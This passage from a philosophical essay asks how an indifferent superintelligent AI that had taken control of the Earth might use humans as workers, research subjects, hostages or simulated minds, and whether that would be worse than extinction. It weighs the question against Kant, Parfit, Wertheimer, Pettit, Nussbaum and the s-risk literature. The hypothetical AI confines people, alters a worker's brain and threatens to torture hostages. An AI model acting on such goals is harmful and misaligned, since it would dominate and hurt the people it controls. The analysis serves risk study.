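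These roles could overlap. An AI might tax people while studying them, and might keep a few thousand alive for study after it had removed the rest. People might also be more valuable in one role because they had been treated badly in another. For example, a population that had lived under forced labour for centuries would be useful for research on forced labour.

### Suffering that serves a purpose

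An indifferent AI has no reason to avoid hurting people when hurting them helps it, and with the resources of a whole star it could cause far more suffering than any human ruler. Researchers call the risk of suffering on such a scale an s-risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines it as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far.

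They suggest that a superintelligence might create huge numbers of workers that can feel pain. Pain teaches an animal to pull its foot away from a fire and to avoid the fire next time. Many species seem to have evolved it, so it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. If it were also the most efficient way to control robots or programs, an indifferent AI would have no reason to look for a kinder one.

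Pain would probably not be the best design. Evolution can only modify existing animals a little at a time, whereas an engineer can start again. A thermostat responds to heat, apparently without suffering. But nobody knows which kinds of learning involve suffering, and an AI that didn't care about the question might never investigate it. Sotala and Gloor also point out that a superintelligence with better values could prevent a great deal of suffering, which is why their title mentions a cure.

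Tobias Baumann (2022), in *Avoiding the Worst*, divides s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks involve suffering as a side effect of activities such as production or research. In agential s-risks, somebody intends to cause harm, for example out of hatred or revenge. Natural s-risks involve suffering that nobody causes, like that of wild animals, perhaps on many planets.

Most uses of people by an indifferent AI would fall under incidental s-risks. Factory farming is similar, because farmers want cheap meat and few of them want animals to suffer. Baumann's distinction affects what might reduce the suffering. Someone who only wants meat will accept a painless substitute if it costs less, but someone who wants revenge won't, because they want the suffering itself.

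Hostages are harder to classify, because the AI would intend their suffering, but only as a means to something else. For example, if a rival AI cared about people, the indifferent AI could threaten to torture them unless the rival gave up some of its territory. This could be worse for people than being completely useless to the AI, since the threat would work best if the AI had many victims and the rival cared about them deeply. The rival could protect them by making it known that it never gives in to threats. But if the indifferent AI didn't believe this, it might carry out the threat to find out whether the rival would give in.

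### Suffering in simulations

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI could do to minds inside its own computer. To understand human psychology, for instance, it might create trillions of detailed simulations of people, put them in different situations and observe how they react. When it had learned what it wanted, it might delete them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment.

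The worry applies only if simulated people can suffer. Many philosophers think that a mind depends on how information is processed, so a computer that did everything a brain does would have the same experiences. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The usual reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing, since a simulated calculator does add. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of pain.

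An AI that replaced living specimens with simulations would reduce suffering if the assumption is false. If it is true, simulations could contain far more people than the Earth ever will. By one rough estimate, a full Dyson swarm could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even if simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of Restrepo's range, a billionth of the swarm could run 10¹⁵ people at once, about 125,000 times the number alive today.

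An AI might also want to simulate evolution, to find out what kinds of intelligent species tend to appear and what they want. The same source estimates that all animals alive at any moment have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. Simulating one neuron for one second might take 10⁷ operations, and 500 million years is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

10²⁵ × 10⁷ × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁴⁸ operations

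which the swarm could perform in less than three weeks. Chance plays a large part in evolution, so the AI would probably want to run it many times. Most of the animals would be insects and tiny worms, and it is even less certain that simulated worms can suffer than that simulated people can.

An AI running simulations to get answers would have good reasons to leave out most of this detail, since computing power used for one simulation isn't available for another. If it needed to know only what values a civilisation ends up with, it could simulate a few thousand important people in detail and everyone else as roughly as characters in a video game. These rough characters might have no experiences at all.

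How much suffering an AI would avoid by using less detailed simulations depends on what it wants to predict. It could probably predict the price of bread in a famine without simulating anyone's hunger in detail. To predict which of two starving friends will betray the other, it might have to simulate both so accurately that the simulated people would feel hunger and fear. A less detailed simulation would spare them but make the prediction less reliable, and an AI indifferent to their suffering would accept that only if it saved enough computing power.

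## Whether being used is wrong, and whether it is worse than extinction

Some people, such as taxpayers or contented approvers, might live pleasantly while an AI used them. If something is still wrong with their situation, the reason must be something other than pain. Philosophers have suggested several possible reasons, mostly with human employers, masters and husbands in mind, and these lead to different conclusions about an AI.

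### Using people merely as a means

People use each other all the time, as when a passenger uses a bus driver to get across town. Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity (1785) allows this, but it requires people to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". To use someone merely as a means is, roughly, to use them without regard to their own ends or to whether they could consent.

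Harming someone in pursuit of a goal isn't always a way of using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of an usher who pushes aside a spectator who is in the way to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. An AI that clears people off land it wants treats them like the spectator, so Kant's ban on using people merely as a means doesn't cover it. The AI still violates his formula, which also requires treating others as ends. But the ban gives no reason to think that using people is worse than exterminating them.

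Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. Kant wrote that the lender can't possibly agree to this. Onora O'Neill turned the remark into a test of possible consent, in which a person can consent to a use only if refusing would prevent it. A mugger's victim loses her money whatever she answers. A customer whose repairman lies about her fridge can't refuse the lie, because she doesn't know about it. Both the mugger and the repairman therefore use someone merely as a means.

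The test seems too strict in some cases. A collapsed jogger can't refuse first aid, yet the passer-by who gives it does nothing wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which a criminal will kill a witness unless he believes a certain lie. To save her, you tell her the lie so that she will repeat it to him. You can't ask her permission, because she would be unconvincing if she knew the truth, but it is hard to believe that you wrong her.

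Parfit also took the word "merely" more literally. On his rough definition, you use someone merely as a means if you use her and regard her as a tool, to be treated in whatever way suits your aims. A gangster might see a barista this way but still pay for his coffee and leave. Parfit concluded that the gangster does nothing wrong to her, even if there is something wrong with his attitude.

An indifferent AI has the gangster's attitude to everyone, so on Parfit's definition it uses all its workers merely as a means, including any it pays well. But if the gangster doesn't wrong the barista, the AI may not wrong a well-paid worker either, and its indifference is mainly a sign of what it would do if its interests changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, Parfit also discussed a broader principle, under which it is also wrong to come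 close to treating someone merely as a means by giving too little weight to their well-being. An AI that cared about people a trillionth as much as about paperclips would violate that principle.

Parfit proposed asking whether people could rationally consent to being used, meaning whether they would have good enough reasons to agree if the choice were theirs. If the only alternative were extinction, most people would have good enough reasons to accept a tolerable life of service, even under an AI that had itself created the threat of extinction. But Parfit also required whoever uses people to try to use them only in ways they could rationally consent to, and an indifferent AI wouldn't be trying to do that.

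Pauline Kleingeld (2020) sets a stricter condition, that anyone who uses other people must, as a matter of moral principle, do so only with their actual consent. An AI that let its workers leave only because forced labour was inefficient would fail this test, since it would stop them leaving as soon as forced labour became efficient.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, but they may still gain from it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer emphasised such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates them with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, so she is much better off than if the seller had never appeared. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the total gain. So if the deal is unfair, it isn't because the seller gains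 more than she does.

Wertheimer compared the price with what the water would sell for in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. The hiker is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one.

Wertheimer's test could give a strange result under an AI. If machines push wages below the cost of living, as Barnett thinks likely, a starvation wage could be the fair market price, and an AI that paid slightly more would exploit nobody. Wertheimer did allow that a price might be non-exploitative without being just. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder would disagree with his test's result, because they think a fair deal has to leave people able to meet their basic needs. Their view has trouble explaining why a rich man who cheats another over a yacht exploits him, but it seems more useful here, where the worry is that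 the market price of human work won't buy food.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt, even in ordinary cases, the argument that an unfair deal can't be worse than no deal if it benefits both sides. On this argument, if an AI may leave people alone, and they would rather serve it than be left alone, it seems odd to blame it for employing them for low pay. The argument is especially weak if the AI has already taken the farms and power stations that people depend on, because refusing to employ them then isn't leaving them alone.

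### A kind master

Suppose the AI houses everyone well and never interferes with them, though nothing could stop it from doing so. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say it still dominates them. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life more or less at will and with impunity. Even if they never do, you are at their mercy and have reason to keep them happy.

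Pettit traces this idea from ancient Rome to the American colonists, who objected to even tiny British taxes because a parliament that could take one penny without their agreement could also take their last. The same complaint applies to a ruling AI that promises a low tax rate.

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, once said of intelligent machines that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's ideas to argue that this would not be lucky. Even a superintelligence that cared about people would have unchecked power over them, as kind owners do over their pets.

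People usually reduce domination by changing institutions, for example by dividing power or holding elections. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that this remedy doesn't work if the domination comes from a gap in ability. Central banks can be independent partly because legislators can change the banks' mandate and sometimes do. But a legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be worth little to people who couldn't tell when to use it or couldn't make the AI obey.

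One weakness of Sparrow's argument is that it treats a friendly superintelligence and an indifferent one as the same kind of master. Both have the same power, but most people would care far more about how each was likely to use it. Domination seems to be a real loss, though probably not the largest that people could suffer under an indifferent AI.

### Seven ways to treat a person as a thing

Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, writes mainly about sex, but her analysis also covers workers and slaves. She finds seven ways of treating a person as a thing:

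- **Instrumentality:** treating the person as a tool for one's own purposes.
- **Denial of autonomy:** treating the person as lacking self-determination.
- **Inertness:** treating the person as lacking agency, and perhaps activity.
- **Fungibility:** treating the person as interchangeable with others, or with things of another kind.
- **Violability:** treating the person as something one may break, smash or break into.
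- **Ownership:** treating the person as something one can buy or sell.
- **Denial of subjectivity:** treating the person as something whose feelings don't need to count.

The seven ways of treating something as an object often occur separately. People treat a ballpoint pen in nearly all these ways, but they treat a Monet painting as precious and irreplaceable, even though somebody owns it and it has no autonomy. An AI might treat its human miners like pens and its human exhibits like Monets. The exhibits would be much safer than the miners but would have no more control over their lives.

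Nussbaum thinks using someone isn't always bad. She sees no harm in resting her head on her lover's stomach as a pillow, provided he doesn't mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. She objects to treating a person mainly or only as a tool. Once a slave-owner does that, she argues, it becomes hard for him to say what is wrong with beating the slave, except that it makes the tool less efficient. Thompson relies on this exception when he argues that an AI's self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

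### Four cases

The table applies each account to four hypothetical people whom an AI uses. An electrician repairs its transformers for good pay and is free to leave. A gardener lives in comfort on its land but isn't allowed to leave. A cleaner hated serving it until it altered her brain, and now she loves the work. A farmer lives on a large island and doesn't know that the AI keeps the islanders there to study them.

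| Account | Electrician | Gardener | Cleaner | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill: could refusing prevent the use? | Yes, so not merely a means | No, so merely a means | Depends on whether she can still refuse | No, so merely a means |
| Kleingeld: does the AI require consent on principle? | Merely a means | Merely a means | Merely a means | Merely a means |
| Wertheimer: are the terms fair? | Depends on the pay | Depends on his keep | Probably exploited | No clear answer |
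| Pettit: could the AI interfere at will? | Dominated unless something protects the right to leave | Dominated | Dominated | Dominated |
| Nussbaum: how does the AI treat the person as a thing? | As a tool | Also as lacking autonomy | Also as violable | As a tool lacking autonomy |

O'Neill and Kleingeld disagree about the electrician. Her day is the same whether the AI lets her leave on principle or because keeping her would be inefficient. O'Neill's test fits how she is treated now, while Kleingeld's is more useful for judging how secure her freedom is. On Pettit's account, her right to leave means little if the AI could cancel it tomorrow. Her position differs much from the gardener's only if something besides the AI's goodwill protects that right, such as its need for skilled workers.

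The **gardener** might get better food and housing than he could earn by gardening in any free market, so on Wertheimer's test the AI may not be exploiting him. He might choose to stay even if he could leave. O'Neill and Pettit would still object to the locked gate, which would matter a great deal to him if he ever wanted to leave.

The **cleaner** is a harder case. She sincerely agrees to her work and would refuse to be changed back. If she can no longer refuse anything the AI asks, her agreement doesn't count as consent. If she can refuse but never wants to, she passes O'Neill's test now, and the wrong must lie in the operation, which she couldn't prevent. Wertheimer's test also counts against the AI, because it got her cheap labour by interfering with her ability to decide. But if the AI had engineered her from birth to love cleaning, no earlier person would have lost anything, and accounts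 based on consent would offer few grounds for objection. Pettit could still object to the AI's power over her, and Nussbaum to its treating a human being as something to design for a purpose.

The farmer resembles a hiker in another example from the philosophical literature. Some lost young men secretly follow the hiker down a mountain because he knows the way. They are too embarrassed to tell him, so he has no chance to refuse. Few people would say they wrong him. One explanation is that secretly using someone is wrong only if that person has a right to decide about it, and the hiker has no right to decide who walks behind him.

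An AI that only watched the farmer might be as innocent as the young men. But this AI also keeps him on the island, and it may let his children die of a disease it could cure, because curing them would spoil the experiment. Both seem much worse than watching him. Exploitation also has a weakness as an explanation of what is wrong here, since the farmer makes no deal with the AI that could be fair or unfair.

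### Whether a mechanism can wrong anyone

A flood can destroy a village without wronging the villagers. Like the flood, an AI might have no experiences and no understanding of morality, even if it planned better than any person.

An AI that couldn't grasp moral reasons might not be an exploiter. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiters must believe their gains wrong the other side, or be negligent in not believing it. Slave-owners who thought slavery was natural were still exploiters, because they ignored plenty of evidence against their view. Such an AI wouldn't be ignoring moral reasons, and it could accurately predict that people would call it unjust without believing they were right. It is also unclear whether a mechanism can benefit from anything, as an exploiter has to, since an AI that achieves its goal of making more paperclips may be no better off.

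Other accounts depend less on what the exploiter thinks. The economist John Roemer defined exploitation by what would happen if one group left society with a certain share of society's property. Roughly, a dominant group exploits a weaker one if the weaker group would gain by leaving and the dominant group would lose. People living under an AI that had taken most of the Earth could easily be in that position, whatever the AI believed.

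Pettit's idea of domination also seems to fit a mechanism such as an AI better than it fits a flood. Unlike a flood, an AI would respond to what people did, so they would have to guess how it would react and avoid provoking a harmful response, much as subjects do with a king.

O'Neill's test depends on whether the person being used has a chance to refuse, so we can apply it without knowing what goes on inside the AI. Calling the AI's action morally wrong is a further claim, and perhaps it makes sense only for agents that can respond to moral reasons. The person is harmed either way. If a machine takes her food, she starves just as she would if a tyrant took it, and anyone able to help has the same reason to do so. The people who built the AI might also have wronged her, as the owner of a dangerous dog can wrong the person it bites.

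Whether being used is better or worse than extinction is a question about outcomes, so it can have an answer even if the AI isn't to blame for either.

### The same future on different views

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can either kill everyone painlessly today or keep ten million people and kill the rest painlessly. If it keeps them, the population stays at ten million for a million years. A good year of life today counts as 1, and a year that is neither good nor bad for the person living it counts as 0.

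A total view of welfare adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If the average year in use is worth just 0.01, the AI's second option adds

10⁷ people × 10⁶ years × 0.01 = 10¹¹

or as much welfare as 100 billion good years. That would be 12.5 good years for each person alive today. If the average is −0.01, the total is minus 100 billion. Extinction adds nothing, so on the total view use is much better than extinction in the first case and much worse in the second. The people living through the two cases might hardly notice the difference.

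It is also hard to say when a life is better than no life. The cleaner who loves her work has a good life if only her feelings count, but her life may be much worse than it feels if freedom and genuine achievement matter too. Greenblatt thinks rewiring a person this thoroughly amounts to death, in which case the original woman isn't there to benefit.

A view that counts **only people who already exist** ignores almost all of those million years. If the ten million people would live another 40 years on average, it counts only 400 million years of life. Suppose the AI still needs skilled workers at first and gives this generation lives worth 0.5 a year, while every later generation gets −0.01. Existing people gain 200 million by being kept, so this view favours use over extinction. The total view also counts the roughly 100 billion that later generations lose, so it favours extinction.

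Many people would find it hard to ignore children's misery just because they aren't born yet. A common compromise is to count future people's suffering as a reason not to create them, but not to count their happiness as a reason to create them. This compromise would also favour extinction here. If the AI could stop its workers from ageing, the people alive today might live through the whole million years, so the distant future would matter even on the narrower view.

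A **suffering-focused view** gives special weight to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. It can reject use even when the average is positive. Suppose 99% of the years are worth 0.1 and the remaining 1% are worth −8.9. The average is

0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 8.9 = 0.01

so the total view still prefers use to extinction. But the future would contain 100 billion years of terrible suffering. Anyone who gave suffering even 12% more weight than happiness would prefer extinction.

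The strictest versions of this view also have the unwelcome implication that it would be better to painlessly end a world of mostly happy people in which a few suffered badly. Extinction also might not prevent the suffering, because an AI that killed its human workers might replace them with simulated ones that suffered more.

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers both extinction and being used permanently. It includes the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for a good future. People who could never again decide what to do with the Earth, let alone the stars, would have lost nearly all of that potential. A century of servitude followed by freedom wouldn't count, however terrible it was, unless it did permanent damage.

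Either outcome would leave very little of humanity's potential, although the definition doesn't rank them. Eight billion people living good lives on Earth for the same million years would be worth 8 × 10¹⁵. The ten million people in use, at an average of 0.01, would have one part in 80,000 of this. Someone who mainly cares about humanity's potential therefore has good reason to put far more effort into preventing both outcomes than into choosing between them. The exception is a future in use that is much worse than nothing, since there is no comparable limit on how bad it could be.

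### Asking AIs to keep people alive

Turchin's letter and others like it ask future AIs to spare humanity. A reader of one such letter worried that it might replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, because its reasons for keeping people alive, such as impressing aliens, weren't clearly reasons to give those people lives worth living. The reader wasn't confident that the letter would change either risk. That caution seems right, but the objection applies to any attempt to persuade an indifferent AI that people are useful.

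The usual reply is that extinction is permanent, while people who survive might one day be better off. The AI could break down or lose a war to a kinder rival, or aliens might rescue the people it uses. On the total view, even a small chance of this can matter a great deal. Suppose an early rescue would give people the good future worth 8 × 10¹⁵, and without one the ten million people would be used for the whole million years. Being used is then better than extinction if the chance of rescue is above the figure in the last column.

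| Average year in use | Total without rescue | Chance of rescue needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −10¹¹ | 1 in 80,000 |
| −1 | −10¹³ | 1 in 800 |
| −100 | −10¹⁵ | 1 in 9 |

This reply is strong if the lives of the people being used are only slightly bad. It is much weaker if the AI tortures people, and someone who thinks no amount of later happiness can make up for torture would reject it. The chance of rescue might be extremely small, because an AI that had secured its power would have spent a long time removing every way to lose it. Life could also get worse, because the AI might find a new use for people that hurts them more, and they would have no say in that either.

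A letter could reduce the risk by asking for more than survival. For instance, it might ask the AI not to keep anyone alive against their will or create people whose lives would be bad. An AI that wanted a few thousand specimens could agree and give up very little, but one that held people hostage would refuse, because its threats would depend on their being unable to choose death.
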